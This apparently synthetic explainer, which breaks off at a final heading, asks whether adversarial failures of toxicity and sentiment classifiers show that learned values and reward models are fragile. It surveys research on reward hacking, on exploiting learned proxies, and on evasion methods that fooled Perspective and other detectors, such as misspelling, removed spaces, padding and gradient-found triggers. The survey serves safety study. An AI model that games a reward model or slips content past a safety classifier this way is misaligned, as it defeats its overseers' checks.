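# Toxicity and Sentiment Classifiers as Evidence on the Fragility of Learned Values

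## What are toxicity classifiers said to show about learned values?

A toxicity classifier is a machine-learning model that scores text for how rude, abusive or hateful it is likely to seem. A sentiment classifier is a similar model that scores text as positive or negative in feeling. Publishers and platforms use toxicity classifiers to decide which comments a moderator should look at first, and companies run sentiment classifiers on product reviews. The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective, a free service that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, has run since 2017. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service and cites falling demand for a standalone tool.

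Small changes to a text can make a toxicity detector misclassify it, as Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2025) note in *TaeBench*, a paper on collecting these altered texts, known as adversarial inputs. The errors are a nuisance for moderators, but they may matter more for AI safety, because a toxicity score is an early and well-studied example of something developers now rely on heavily, a learned number that stands in for what people value. Companies that build chatbots train them against a reward model, a language model retrained on human comparisons to score how good each response is. If a learned score for rudeness fails when someone tries to fool it, perhaps a learned score for goodness will too. An obvious objection is that the older classifiers were small and narrow and learned from poor labels, so their failures are weak evidence about anything built since.

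### How the two kinds of scorer are built

A toxicity classifier starts with comments and people to read them. Annotators mark each comment as toxic or not. Where ten people read the same comment and seven call it toxic, the developers can use 0.7 as the label. The model turns the text into numbers, passes them through layers of adjustable weights (its parameters) and ends with a single number z, which can be of any size. A logistic function then squeezes z into the range from 0 to 1:

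s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training compares the score s with the human label t and adjusts the parameters to reduce the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −[t · log s + (1 − t) · log(1 − s)]

If annotators called a comment toxic (t = 1), the loss is 0.11 for a score of 0.9 and 2.30 for a score of 0.1. Training reduces this loss over a large set of comments, which pulls the scores towards the human labels. Sentiment classifiers are trained the same way, often with the star ratings of reviews as labels. The score estimates how likely readers are to call the text toxic (or positive), not how bad the text is, so a mild insult that everybody recognizes can score higher than a veiled threat.

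The simplest classifiers of this type give each word a weight and add the weights up. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a much more complex model that reads raw bytes instead of words, so misspellings and emojis do not fall outside its vocabulary. It considers blocks of one to four bytes around each position and learns how much weight to give each block. The developers first pretrained the model on a large body of general text, without toxicity labels, by blanking out stretches of text and having the model fill them in. Half of that text came from a multilingual web collection and half from a private store of about 4.6 billion messages and comments. They then trained the model on 38 million labelled records, which were drawn from real traffic to the service and heavily skewed towards English.

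Reward models need a different kind of label. People find it hard to say that a chatbot's answer deserves 6.3 out of 10, and easier to say which of two answers they prefer. So annotators see a prompt x and two responses, and pick one. To turn such choices into a score, developers borrow a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking from paired comparisons. It treats each response as having a hidden strength r, and makes the probability that response a beats response b depend only on the gap between them:

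P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x, a) − r(x, b))))

If a is the response that the annotator chose, the loss for that comparison is the negative logarithm of this probability:

loss = −log [1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x, a) − r(x, b))))]

If a reward model scores the first response 2 and the second 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that the annotator prefers the first. The loss is 0.31 if the annotator did prefer the first and 1.31 if not, in which case training lowers the first score and raises the second, pushing them towards the reverse order. Adding 10 to both scores changes neither the probability nor the loss. A reward therefore has no natural zero or ceiling, and a reward of 3 is meaningful only when compared with another response's reward.

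A toxicity classifier applies the logistic function to the score of one text, while a reward model applies the same function to the difference between the scores of two. In practice, they also differ in the underlying model, the question annotators are asked and how people use the score. The table compares Perspective's 2022 model, using figures from Lees and colleagues, with a typical reward model, whose entries are rough orders of magnitude.

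| | Toxicity classifier (Perspective, 2022) | Reward model (typical) |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | About 102 million parameters | Usually billions of parameters |
| Training data | Pretraining on web text and about 4.6 billion comments, then 38 million labelled records | Pretraining as a general language model, then tens of thousands to millions of comparisons |
| Labels | Is this comment toxic? | Which of these two responses is better? |
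| Score | Between 0 and 1 | Any number, meaningful only beside another |
| Use | Sorting comments for moderators; also filtering generated text | Training a chatbot, or choosing among its drafts |

Perspective had far more labels than most reward models get, which is the opposite of what one might expect. The row on use probably matters most for what follows. A commenter who wants to get an insult past a filter tries a few spellings. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training a chatbot on a reward model, adjusts the chatbot over many thousands of scored responses, always towards whatever scored higher. Both optimize against a score, meaning they search for text that the score rates well or train a model to produce it, but reinforcement learning does this far more intensively.

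### What "value is fragile" means

The larger claim comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's short essay *Value is Fragile* (2009), which holds that a future will be nearly worthless unless the goal system shaping it inherits human morals reliably and in detail. His main example is boredom. A mind with almost all human values, but no wish to avoid repetition, would find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. In another example, the mind keeps the pleasant feeling of having made a discovery or helped a friend but drops the requirement that the discovery or the friend be real. In both examples, one missing piece ruins everything. Yudkowsky allows that "not every single blow will shatter all value," but says that more than one kind of blow would do so on its own.

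All his examples are omissions, and he leaves the long defence of the thesis to his other posts. Several different claims have since gathered under the name, and a person can hold one without the others:

- Two slightly different sets of values, each optimized very hard, lead to futures that look nearly worthless by each other's standards.
- People or machines that start with slightly different attitudes would still disagree after long reflection.
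- Real AI systems will in fact optimize hard enough for small differences to matter.

Fooled classifiers bear on the claim about small errors under strong optimization, not on where reflection leads. Even then, whether the claim holds depends on the values. For example, an agent told to make at least one paperclip would be fully satisfied with the future created by an agent told to make as many as possible. The post *On the fragility of values* concludes that values are fairly robust once someone has spelled them out in full, but fragile at the stage of defining them. If that is right, the learning step is where to look for trouble, and learned scores are relevant evidence.

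Fragility can be understood as a measure of sensitivity, meaning how much of the original value survives a particular change to a score. The answer depends on both the change and the process that uses the score. The same flawed score can be ruinous when an agent maximizes it without limit and harmless when a cautious system uses it as one input among several.

The mathematics shows how much hangs on the choice of change. Let u be the true value of each outcome and û the learned score, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε, anywhere. Let p be the outcome with the highest learned score and q the truly best one. Then u(p) ≥ û(p) − ε, because the score is off by at most ε at p. Next, û(p) ≥ û(q), because p has the top score. And û(q) ≥ u(q) − ε. Put together:

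u(p) ≥ u(q) − 2ε

However hard anyone optimizes the score, they lose at most 2ε. Under this kind of error value is sturdy.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, consider errors that are rare rather than small. They model researchers who compare an agent's values with human values and deploy the agent if the two disagree on at most a fraction β of all possible states of the world. They call an agent's values catastrophic if optimizing them without limit drives human value to its lowest point, however the agent optimizes. If humans rate no state as perfect, a catastrophic agent can pass the test whenever β allows disagreement on even one state. Their example is a railway junction with two switches and two trains, which has four possible states. Humans rate the crash 0 and the other three states 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. The agent agrees on those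 three but rates the crash 1.0, so it crashes the trains. With twenty switches there are over a million states, and an agent that misjudges only the crash agrees with humans on more than 99.9999% of them.

If humans rate some states as perfect, the test can be looser, because a catastrophic agent must then misjudge all of those states as well as one terrible state. But Cross and colleagues prove that in a continuous world, however strict the test is, some catastrophic agent passes it. They prove this by adding a spike to the agent's values at the worst point. The spike is so thin that sampling almost never lands on it.

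Cross acknowledges in *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?*, a plain-language account of the work, that these theorems show such agents exist but not how likely training is to produce one. The spikes are artificial, so an optimist can argue that no real learning process would create one.

Developers report a classifier's accuracy as an average over a sample of comments. A high average still allows rare, large errors, so it does not provide the 2ε guarantee. Adversarial inputs show that such errors occur in practice, since each is a real text that a trained model, accurate on average, gets badly wrong. Whether reward models have similar errors, whether an optimizer reaches them, and how much harm results when it does are further questions.

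Optimizing a proxy that ignores half of what matters does not always do harm. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, gives an example with two goods, happiness x and beauty y. True value is x + y, and resources limit the pair to 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best attainable point is about (3.32, 3.32), worth 6.64. An optimizer that maximizes only happiness reaches about (4.25, 0), worth 4.25. That is a loss for a society that started at (3, 3), worth 6, but a small gain for one that started at (2, 2), worth 4.

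Neth also distinguishes a proxy that leaves out part of the target from one that tracks something merely correlated with it. A toxicity score can be either, depending on what it is used to measure. It leaves out nearly everything about good writing, so a system that minimizes it may produce bland text that is truly inoffensive. When the score is used to measure toxic meaning, it may be tracking words that usually go with abuse. A system can then lower the score while keeping the abuse, and only in this case has the score failed to measure toxicity.

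### The argument, step by step

A short literature search found no one who makes the full argument from toxicity or sentiment classifiers to the fragility of learned values. The argument below is therefore a reconstruction, though each part has defenders in print.

1. Toxicity and sentiment classifiers are learned value proxies: each has been fitted to human judgements so that its score stands in for something people care about.
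2. These classifiers break when someone optimizes against the score, since small changes of wording can buy a good score without a good text.
3. A reward model is the same kind of thing, a neural network fitted to a finite set of human judgements.
4. So a reward model will break when a system optimizes against its score.

In this argument, "break" means that the score no longer tracks the quality of the text. Value fragility is the further claim that most of what people value is then lost. When a chatbot learns to pad its answers because the reward model favours length, that is a break, but it only wastes some of its users' time.

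The likeness between classifiers and reward models is the step in the argument with the most support in the general literature. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2021) imagine one neural network that defines a learned utility function and another tasked with maximizing it. They argue that the second network has an incentive to find and exploit errors in the first, much as an attacker finds adversarial inputs. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, add that if gaming a value proxy becomes hard enough, the easiest way to get a high score is to do what the proxy was meant to measure. In a theoretical paper, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse and colleagues (2022) call a proxy hackable if raising the proxy reward can lower the true reward, and find that a proxy must meet demanding standards to be unhackable. They suggest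 treating learned rewards as "auxiliaries to policy learning, rather than specifications that should be optimized".

The research nonprofit FAR.AI makes the broadest version of the argument. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), it argues that every machine-learning system with a non-trivial task is exploitable by default, and that most plans for aligning a powerful AI rely on helper systems which the powerful one could exploit. The risk depends on whether training rewards the powerful system for doing so. FAR.AI subjectively rates the risk as high under reinforcement learning on a reward model, where exploiting the helper is part of the training objective, and as low to medium when a model only imitates human demonstrations, since training then pushes it to match the examples.

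FAR.AI also addresses the strongest objection to the argument, that vulnerable systems may just not be very capable. Its counterexample is KataGo, a Go program that plays far above human level. FAR.AI researchers trained an adversary with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it beat KataGo in 97% of games, so KataGo's skill had not made it robust. But Go is a narrow game, and FAR.AI grants that systems that are both general and highly capable might be naturally robust. In March 2023 it estimated a 20% chance that the problem would be solved before AI transforms the economy and society, a 45% chance that it would be solved afterwards, and a 35% chance that it would never be solved.

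The closest thing to an explicit argument from a narrow text classifier is about violence. *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* (2022), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports on a project at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. Redwood trained a language model on about 4,300 Alex Rider fan fiction stories and had people label possible continuations by whether anyone got hurt. It then trained a classifier on those labels to estimate the chance of injury, and the system allowed a continuation only if that chance was below 0.8%. Contractors searched for continuations that described an injury but still scored low, and Redwood retrained the classifier on about 6,000 of them. After that, contractors took an average of 26 minutes to find a new one, up from 13, but they kept finding them. One method was to open tenderly, have a body part suddenly explode,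 and then add advertising copy.

The essay presents all this as a direct test of a question that people had argued about mostly as philosophy: does an AI trained on labelled examples absorb the category its trainers had in mind? It separates two ways of failing. A system may understand too little about the world, which greater ability should cure. Or it may understand the world well and have learned the wrong boundary, which greater ability need not cure. Some of Redwood's cases look like plain ignorance. In one, Jackie must press a button before a timer runs out or a crate will crush her legs, and the continuation reads only that the timer ran out. Whoever misses the injury there has failed to draw an inference. The exploding bodies are harder to explain that way, since the injury is stated outright and the distraction comes after it. (An older dispute, about whether a network trained on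 smiling faces has learned happiness or only its look, turns on the same distinction.)

Redwood's system also produced the other kind of failure, which comes from omission. In an early batch of continuations for a scene with a bomb, the only one to pass the threshold was an author's note to the reader. The Astral Codex Ten essay interprets this as the system finding the least violent genre of text. The classifier was correct that the note was harmless, but nobody wanted the story to continue that way.

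### Objections, and the weight of a failure

Three objections try to keep the failures of older classifiers from counting against reward models:

- The classifiers were small, and a small model may lean on telltale words because it cannot follow what a sentence means.
- Their labels were sparse and biased, so a model could learn them faithfully and still be wrong about toxicity.
- They had no pretraining, so all they knew of language came from comments collected for a single task.

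Perspective's 2022 model fits this description only in part. It is small by present standards, at 102 million parameters, but it had 38 million labelled records and extensive pretraining. Even so, Lees and colleagues describe the work against deliberate attacks as ongoing, though they report better results on disguised text than earlier models gave. Anyone who cites or dismisses a classifier's failure as evidence therefore needs to specify the classifier. Having many labels does not rule out bias either, because averaging judgements does not remove a flaw that all the labellers share.

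What the objections have in common is that each offers a reason why these classifiers would have failed anyway, whether or not learned values are fragile. Probability theory has a standard way to express this. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Multiply the prior odds by that ratio and the result is the new odds:

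new odds = prior odds × P(evidence if true) / P(evidence if false)

Evidence is weak when the ratio is close to 1, even if it is vivid, well documented and easy to reproduce.

Learned values are fragile if a score learned from human judgements with today's methods loses most of the value once a system optimizes it hard. Small models with poor labels fail at most things, so suppose, using invented numbers, that narrow classifiers would fail with probability 0.95 if learned values are fragile and 0.90 if they are not. Seeing the classifiers fail would then multiply the odds of fragility by 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, which would move a person who began at 50% to about 51%.

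On the same numbers, success would have been more informative than failure, because nearly everyone expected the narrow classifiers to fail. If the classifiers had held up, the likelihood ratio would have been 0.05 / 0.10, and the same person's confidence would have dropped from 50% to 33%.

The result depends on the second probability, the chance of seeing these failures even if the method is sound. Someone who thinks a sound method would have taught even a small classifier to recognise toxicity fairly well might put it at 0.30 instead of 0.90, and the same failures would then raise a 50% credence to 76%. That person and the sceptic can agree on every experiment and disagree only about how well a small model with noisy labels should have done.

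Adding more examples also helps less than it seems to. Ten independent failures, each with a ratio of 1.06, would raise 50% to about 63%. But ten classifiers that learned from similar comments with similar labels are not independent, and if one cause explains all ten failures, the tenth adds almost nothing to the first. A failure is stronger evidence if it persists when the suspected cause is gone, such as the same dependence on single words in a large pretrained model with careful labels. The sceptic did not expect that failure, and so would give it a probability well below 0.90 under "not fragile".

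## How did small changes of wording fool these classifiers?

Most of the evidence that toxicity and sentiment classifiers break comes from five experiments published between 2017 and 2020. These experiments, which people tend to cite together, exposed three separate weaknesses. The first is dependence on spelling, where a misspelt insult no longer raises the score. The second is keyword reliance, where a word raises or lowers the score whatever the text means. The third is failure under search, where a person or program searches until it finds text that the classifier gets wrong. The larger argument about learned values concerns systems that optimize against a score, but several of the best-known experiments did not involve any optimization.

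### Misspelt insults

Jigsaw opened a public demonstration of Perspective on 23 February 2017, according to the University of Washington, and engineers at the university fooled it within days. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) took nine rude comments about climate change, Brexit and the US election from the demonstration site and altered the insults by hand. They misspelt the words or broke them up with punctuation or spaces, trying different versions until the toxicity score dropped. Misspelling an insult in one comment lowered its score from 84% to 20%. The average over the nine comments fell from 85% to 14%, though a human reader would still recognize every insult.

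A toy classifier of the simplest kind, which adds up word weights, shows how a single letter can do this. Let the bias, a fixed starting value for the total, be −2, the weight of "idiot" +4, the weight of "love" −1.5, and the weight of every other word 0. "You idiot" then has a total of 2, which the logistic function turns into the score:

1 / (1 + e^(−2)) = 0.88

If the commenter misspells the insult, the model has no weight for it, so the total drops to −2 and the score to 0.12, the same as for an empty comment. Adding "love" to the correctly spelled insult cancels only part of the insult's weight, giving a total of 0.5 and a score of 0.62. "You are not an idiot" still scores 0.88, because "not" has a weight of zero. Giving "not" a negative weight would be a poor fix, since it would also lower the score of "you are not welcome here".

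Perspective's scores in 2017 looked much like this. Hosseini and colleagues found that most misspelt and random words got the same score, 34%, as would be expected if the model gave unfamiliar words a default score. Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano (2018), in *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks*, describe the model as logistic regression and neural networks with bag-of-words features, which record word counts but not word order. The model was not public, so outsiders could not check how closely it matched that description.

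Hosseini and colleagues reported edits that worked, on a sample of only nine comments. Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano took 24 rude comments from the same site and generated 1,000 random disguises of each at each of two strengths. The average score fell below 0.5 for 18 of the 24 comments at the milder strength and for 22 at the stronger one. These results are more convincing because they weren't selected for success. But they concede that a heavy enough disguise also defeats human readers, and a low score for an insult people can't read shouldn't count as a mistake.

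In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) rebuilt seven hate speech detectors from earlier papers, so they knew the detectors' inner workings. They trained the detectors on Wikipedia comments or tweets, then wrote scripts that altered the hateful texts without using the detectors' scores. Five of the detectors took words as input, and the other two took short strings of characters. The table gives each group's range of F1 scores on hate speech. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of hate speech that a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct.

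| Scripted change | Five word-based detectors | Two character-based detectors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43–0.76 | 0.75 |
| Typos | 0.23–0.40 | 0.55–0.60 |
| Digits in place of letters | 0.00–0.19 | 0.59–0.61 |
| Word boundaries removed | 0.00–0.01 | 0.54–0.56 |
| Common words added | 0.04–0.64 | 0.48–0.50 |

Only some of the seven detectors resembled the toy classifier. One of the word-based detectors was a logistic regression over words and short phrases, roughly the toy model with many more weights. One of the character-based detectors applied logistic regression to strings of up to five characters, and the other fed such strings into a small neural network. Misspellings hurt these two character-based detectors less because a misspelt word still contains many of its original strings.

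The remaining four were neural networks with recurrent layers, which process words in order and can in principle let "not" change the effect of the next word. This did not protect them against misspelling, because a word-based network replaces every word outside its fixed vocabulary with the same "unknown" marker, so a misspelled insult is lost before it reaches the recurrent layers.

Perspective had changed by the time Gröndahl and colleagues tested it. When they repeated the nine edits from 2017, the comment that had dropped to 20% scored 94%, and the lowest of the nine scored 38%. But when they removed the spaces between words and added the word "love", all nine comments scored 37% or less. Adding "love", the word that gave the paper its title, had very little effect on the seven detectors. Removing the spaces had already taken the word-based detectors to 0.01 or below, and adding "love"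 moved the character-based ones by only another 0.01 or 0.02.

Developers can fix much of this if they know which changes to expect. After Gröndahl and colleagues added examples with digits in place of letters to the training data, six of the seven detectors returned to within 0.02 of their original F1 or exceeded it. Adding altered examples did not help word-based detectors when spaces were removed, because a whole comment then becomes one unfamiliar word. Perspective's 2022 model has no fixed vocabulary, according to Lees and colleagues. Dependence on spelling is therefore mostly a limit of how a classifier takes in text. It is weak evidence about whether the classifier has learned what makes a comment toxic, because a person who could not make out the word would also miss the insult.

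### Words without their meaning

Keyword reliance is harder to excuse, because the classifier recognizes every word and still gets the sentence wrong. Hosseini and colleagues also negated the same nine comments, changing one to say that people who voted for a certain candidate are not idiots. The negated comments scored between 65% and 84%, not far below the originals' 79% to 91%. Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano later got 86% for the negated comment about voters. The score fell to 25% when they deleted "not idiots" and to 24% when they replaced it with "clever". Most of the score came from the word "idiots", as in the toy classifier.

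This kind of error raises the score of harmless text, so it doesn't help anyone hide abuse, but it does give a clue to what the classifier learned. The clue is imperfect because "they're not stupid" is an odd thing to write and some readers may still find it a little rude, so the right score may not be close to zero. A similar doubt applies to swearing. When Gröndahl and colleagues added a swear word to "I love you", Perspective's score rose from 0.02 to 0.77. The sentence is clearly not hateful, but Perspective was built to detect rudeness, and many people consider swearing rude.

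Padding also exploits keyword reliance, but it does so by adding words associated with harmless text. Gröndahl and colleagues argue that it works because classifiers judge by "*prevalence* instead of *presence*". One hateful sentence makes a comment hateful however much pleasant material surrounds it, but a classifier weighs all the words and picks the class they favour on balance. Oddly, the detector most like the toy model resisted padding best, with its F1 falling only from 0.50 to 0.48. Gröndahl and colleagues attribute this to its training data. Most of the tweets that did not count as hate speech were still offensive, so the detector had not learned to treat everyday words as a sign that a tweet was not hateful.

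The most careful test of keyword reliance was *HateCheck*, in which Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) supplemented the usual overall accuracy figures with separate tests of specific abilities. They interviewed 21 people at organizations that deal with online hate, reviewed earlier research, and chose 29 abilities to test, such as handling negation or recognizing a harmless use of a slur. They wrote 3,728 short test cases, many from templates that repeat a sentence with different groups named in it. In every case they kept, at least four of five annotators agreed with the intended label, which leaves little doubt about the right answers.

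Röttger and colleagues tested four systems. Two were versions of BERT, a language model that Google had pretrained on general text, and the team trained each version further on a different collection of tweets. The other two were commercial systems, Perspective and a moderation tool called SiftNinja. For Perspective, the team used the score for attacks on identity rather than the general toxicity score. The table shows the percentage of cases that Perspective and the BERT models labelled correctly in seven of the 29 tests.

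| What the text does | Correct label | Perspective | BERT (25,000 tweets) | BERT (100,000 tweets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expresses hate with profanity | Hateful | 100.0 | 82.9 | 72.9 |
| Swears harmlessly | Not hateful | 98.0 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| Expresses hate with a slur | Hateful | 66.0 | 60.4 | 41.0 |
| Reclaims a slur | Not hateful | 28.4 | 39.5 | 33.3 |
| Expresses hate by negating something positive | Hateful | 96.4 | 85.0 | 60.7 |
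| Negates a hateful statement | Not hateful | 3.8 | 12.8 | 12.0 |
| Quotes hate in order to denounce it | Not hateful | 15.6 | 26.6 | 32.9 |

On sentences with negation, Perspective classified 96.4% of the hateful ones and 3.8% of the harmless ones correctly. It labeled nearly all of them hateful, so the 96.4% doesn't show that it could tell the two apart. SiftNinja hardly flagged anything, so it got 96.2% of the negated hateful statements right, since these are harmless, but caught only 9.0% of the hateful cases overall.

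Röttger and colleagues take the results on profanity to show that Perspective and the BERT models can distinguish between different uses of a swear word. That may be too generous. Their harmless examples include someone swearing about the day they have had, which names no group of people, while the hateful examples do name one. A classifier that simply added a weight for the swear word to a weight for the group would pass both tests. (Weights on group names bring their own trouble, in the form of unfairly high scores for harmless mentions of a group.)

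By this time Perspective handled altered spelling and spacing fairly well, correctly labelling between 68% and 89% of the hateful cases in each of five tests. But it correctly labelled only 3.8% of the negated hateful statements. These figures come from a different score and different texts than the 2017 experiment, so they do not measure progress exactly. Still, they suggest that a classifier can largely lose its dependence on spelling while still relying on keywords. The result for negated hate also calls for some caution, because its 133 cases come from templates that name seven groups in turn, which implies only about 19 distinct sentences.

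The BERT results are more informative than Perspective's in one respect, because BERT's representation of a word depends on the words around it, which gives it the means to treat "not" properly. Both versions still got nearly nine in ten of the negated hateful statements wrong. Röttger and colleagues say that such tests cannot show whether the training data or the model's design is at fault. But they point out that the two BERT models share a design and often differ in their results, for example by 24 percentage points on hate that negates something positive, which indicates that the data matters a great deal.

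Other researchers have since built on these tests. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) provides tests similar to the English *HateCheck* in ten languages, and *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) applied them to a chatbot. In *Critical Perspectives*, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) wrote a new set of difficult sentences to test Perspective after its 2022 update and still found what they call "troubling shortcomings" in several categories of toxicity.

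### Failure under search

None of these researchers searched very hard for wording that would fool a classifier. Röttger and colleagues wrote their cases to cover a list of abilities, not to defeat a particular model. Gröndahl and colleagues' scripts and Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano's random disguises did not take the scores into account. Hosseini and colleagues did watch the score as they tried one edit after another, a very light form of optimization, but they say they did not try to find the best edit. Two studies from 2019 automated the search.

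Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019), in *White-to-Black*, attacked Perspective without access to its parameters. As a stand-in, they trained a toxicity classifier on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments released by Google's parent company. Because they had the stand-in's parameters, they could calculate which character change would lower its score the most. They ran this search on thousands of toxic comments and trained a second network to imitate the results. That network then altered 136 toxic comments until the stand-in rated each below 0.5, and the researchers sent the altered comments to Perspective.

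Changing about five characters per comment lowered Perspective's average score from 0.90 to 0.67. Gil and colleagues counted a score above 0.7 as toxic, a score below 0.3 as non-toxic, and anything between as uncertain. In their summary, they report that Perspective misclassified 42% of the altered comments, but that figure includes comments that only moved from toxic to uncertain. Human judgments changed much less, with five annotators judging 87.6% of a set of altered comments toxic, compared with 89.8% of unaltered ones. Those altered comments came from a different version of the attacking network than the one used on Perspective. That version typically needed more changes to fool the stand-in, so its comments were probably no easier to read.

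This study also shows how much more effective a deliberate search is than random changes. Random changes had to alter an average of 56 characters to change the stand-in's verdict, while the trained network needed about five and the most thorough search needed 3.2. A classifier can therefore look robust against accidental typos and still be easy to defeat on purpose. But Gil and colleagues searched only for changes of spelling, and these were much less effective against Perspective than against the stand-in. On Perspective, the average altered comment fell below the cutoff for toxic by no more than 0.03.

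Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, attacked models for several language tasks without relying on misspellings. One of the models was a sentiment classifier for film reviews, a recurrent network with an accuracy of 86.4%. They searched for a short sequence of words, which they call a trigger, that would make the classifier misjudge almost any review placed after it. They excluded words that express sentiment, because putting "awful" in front of a positive review, for example, could change the classifier's verdict for a legitimate reason.

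The classifier represents each word as a list of numbers, e. For a batch of reviews, the program calculates the gradient g, which gives the direction in which the loss for the wrong label rises fastest as those numbers change. Replacing the word with another, whose numbers are e′, changes the loss by approximately

(e′ − e) · g

The program picks the replacement that lowers this loss the most, then does the same for the next word. In the toy classifier, this search would return the words with the most negative weights.

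A three-word trigger cut the classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Another, built for negative reviews, cut accuracy on those from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers were more effective. Accuracy on positive reviews was 46% with a one-word trigger and 13% with a ten-word trigger. Wallace and colleagues built the triggers on one set of reviews and tested them on another, so the effect was not limited to the reviews used to build them. Each trigger was a string of nonsense placed before an intact review, so a person could still easily tell what the reviewer thought.

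They also attacked a sentiment classifier built on ELMo, an early pretrained language model that represents each word according to its context. Adding four characters cut its accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%. So pretraining did not make the classifier safe, but the two attacks differ too much to show whether it helped.

To find out why the triggers work, Wallace and colleagues looked most closely at a different task, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The most effective triggers were words strongly associated with a particular answer in the training data, and "nobody" was both the most effective and the most strongly associated. The models were again relying on keywords, though not ones a person would think to list. Wallace and colleagues did not report the same analysis for sentiment, so this is only a likely explanation for the film reviews.

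The sentiment experiment is the strongest of the five as evidence for the larger argument. The words were in the classifier's vocabulary and the reviews kept their meaning, but a program optimizing against the score found a few words that overrode everything else. One possible defence is to screen out nonsense, and *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) notes that simple rules can easily detect sequences like these. But *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) had already reported triggers that look natural to people and still work. The search also used the classifier's gradients, which a chatbot in training usually can't do because reinforcement learning normally works from the scores alone. But the search could only add a few words to a finished review, while a chatbot can change everything it writes.

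## Do low toxicity scores still mean less toxic text after selection?

Developers also use toxicity classifiers to make language models less toxic, using the scores to choose which texts a model learns from or which of its drafts a user sees. This is closer to how developers use reward models than the earlier attacks were, and it raises the question of whether the score still tracks toxicity in the resulting text.

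Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, collected human ratings to find out. They compared several versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter language model they had trained on a large collection of web pages. For each version, annotators read 300 prompts with the model's continuations and judged whether the continuation added any toxicity. At least three people rated each text. The researchers counted "toxic" and "very toxic" as 1 and "not toxic" as 0, left out the few "not sure" answers, and took the average. Because detoxified models rarely write anything with a high Perspective score, the researchers drew 30% of the texts from the upper half of the scale, then weighted the averages to correct for the oversampling.

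For the ordinary model, without detoxification, Perspective scores were a fair guide: annotators called texts toxic more often as the scores rose. The rank correlation was 0.49, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Disagreement among the annotators may partly explain why it was not higher. Their agreement was 0.49 on a different scale, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Their instructions did not specify whether to count sarcasm, neutral reports of crimes or quotations of someone else's abuse. Perspective was also trained on forum comments rather than machine-written text.

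### Lowering the score

Welbl and colleagues then tried three ways of making the model less toxic, alone and in combination:

- **Training filter.** They deleted every web page with a Perspective score above a threshold and trained a new model on the rest. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left only 22% of the pages.
- **Output filter.** The model wrote up to four continuations, and the system returned the first one that a separate BERT classifier scored below 0.01. If none passed, it returned the one with the lowest score.
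- **Steering.** A method called PPLM attached a small toxicity classifier to the model's internal activations. As the model wrote, PPLM shifted those activations towards text that the classifier rated as harmless.

The table shows the percentage of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5 on Perspective. The last two columns give the rank correlation between each classifier's scores and the human ratings.

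| Method | Toxic prompts | Harmless prompts | Perspective and humans | BERT and humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 37% | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Steering | 80% | 22% | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Output filter | 29% | 2% | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Strictest training filter | 24% | 4% | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Training and output filters | 5% | 0% | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| All three | 8% | 1% | 0.49 | 0.60 |

According to Perspective, the filters removed nearly all the toxicity. Such comparisons are safer within one paper than across papers, because Perspective changes over time. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, 2023) rescored all the models in a well-known benchmark with a newer version of Perspective, and their toxicity ranking changed. Welbl and colleagues' claim of a 17-fold improvement over earlier work, measured on harmless prompts, relies on scores from an older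 paper.

On average, lower scores did still mean less toxic text. Across methods, the average human toxicity rating fell roughly in step with the average Perspective score. In a separate test with tweets as prompts, the strictest training filter reduced the average human rating from about 0.1 to between 0.02 and 0.04.

High scores, however, became much less reliable. Among continuations that scored above 0.75, annotators found far fewer toxic texts than the scores implied, and the gap grew as the researchers applied stronger detoxification methods or combined them. After strong detoxification, most of these high-scoring texts were false positives. They included a description of a beer, which scored 0.90, and an advertisement for double bass and bassoon lessons, which scored 0.95. Five of the seven examples that Welbl and colleagues print in one list contain the letters of an ethnic slur inside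 a harmless word, such as "spiciness" or "spiccato". The researchers do not comment on this, but it looks like the dependence on spelling seen in earlier experiments, here raising the scores of harmless text.

Many other false positives mentioned an identity term, a word that names a social group. In the ordinary model's output, the word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all texts and 4.1% of those that scored above 0.5. With the strictest training filter, it appeared in 30.2% of the texts that scored above 0.5. One researcher read 50 of these texts and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear.

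### Base rates or fragility?

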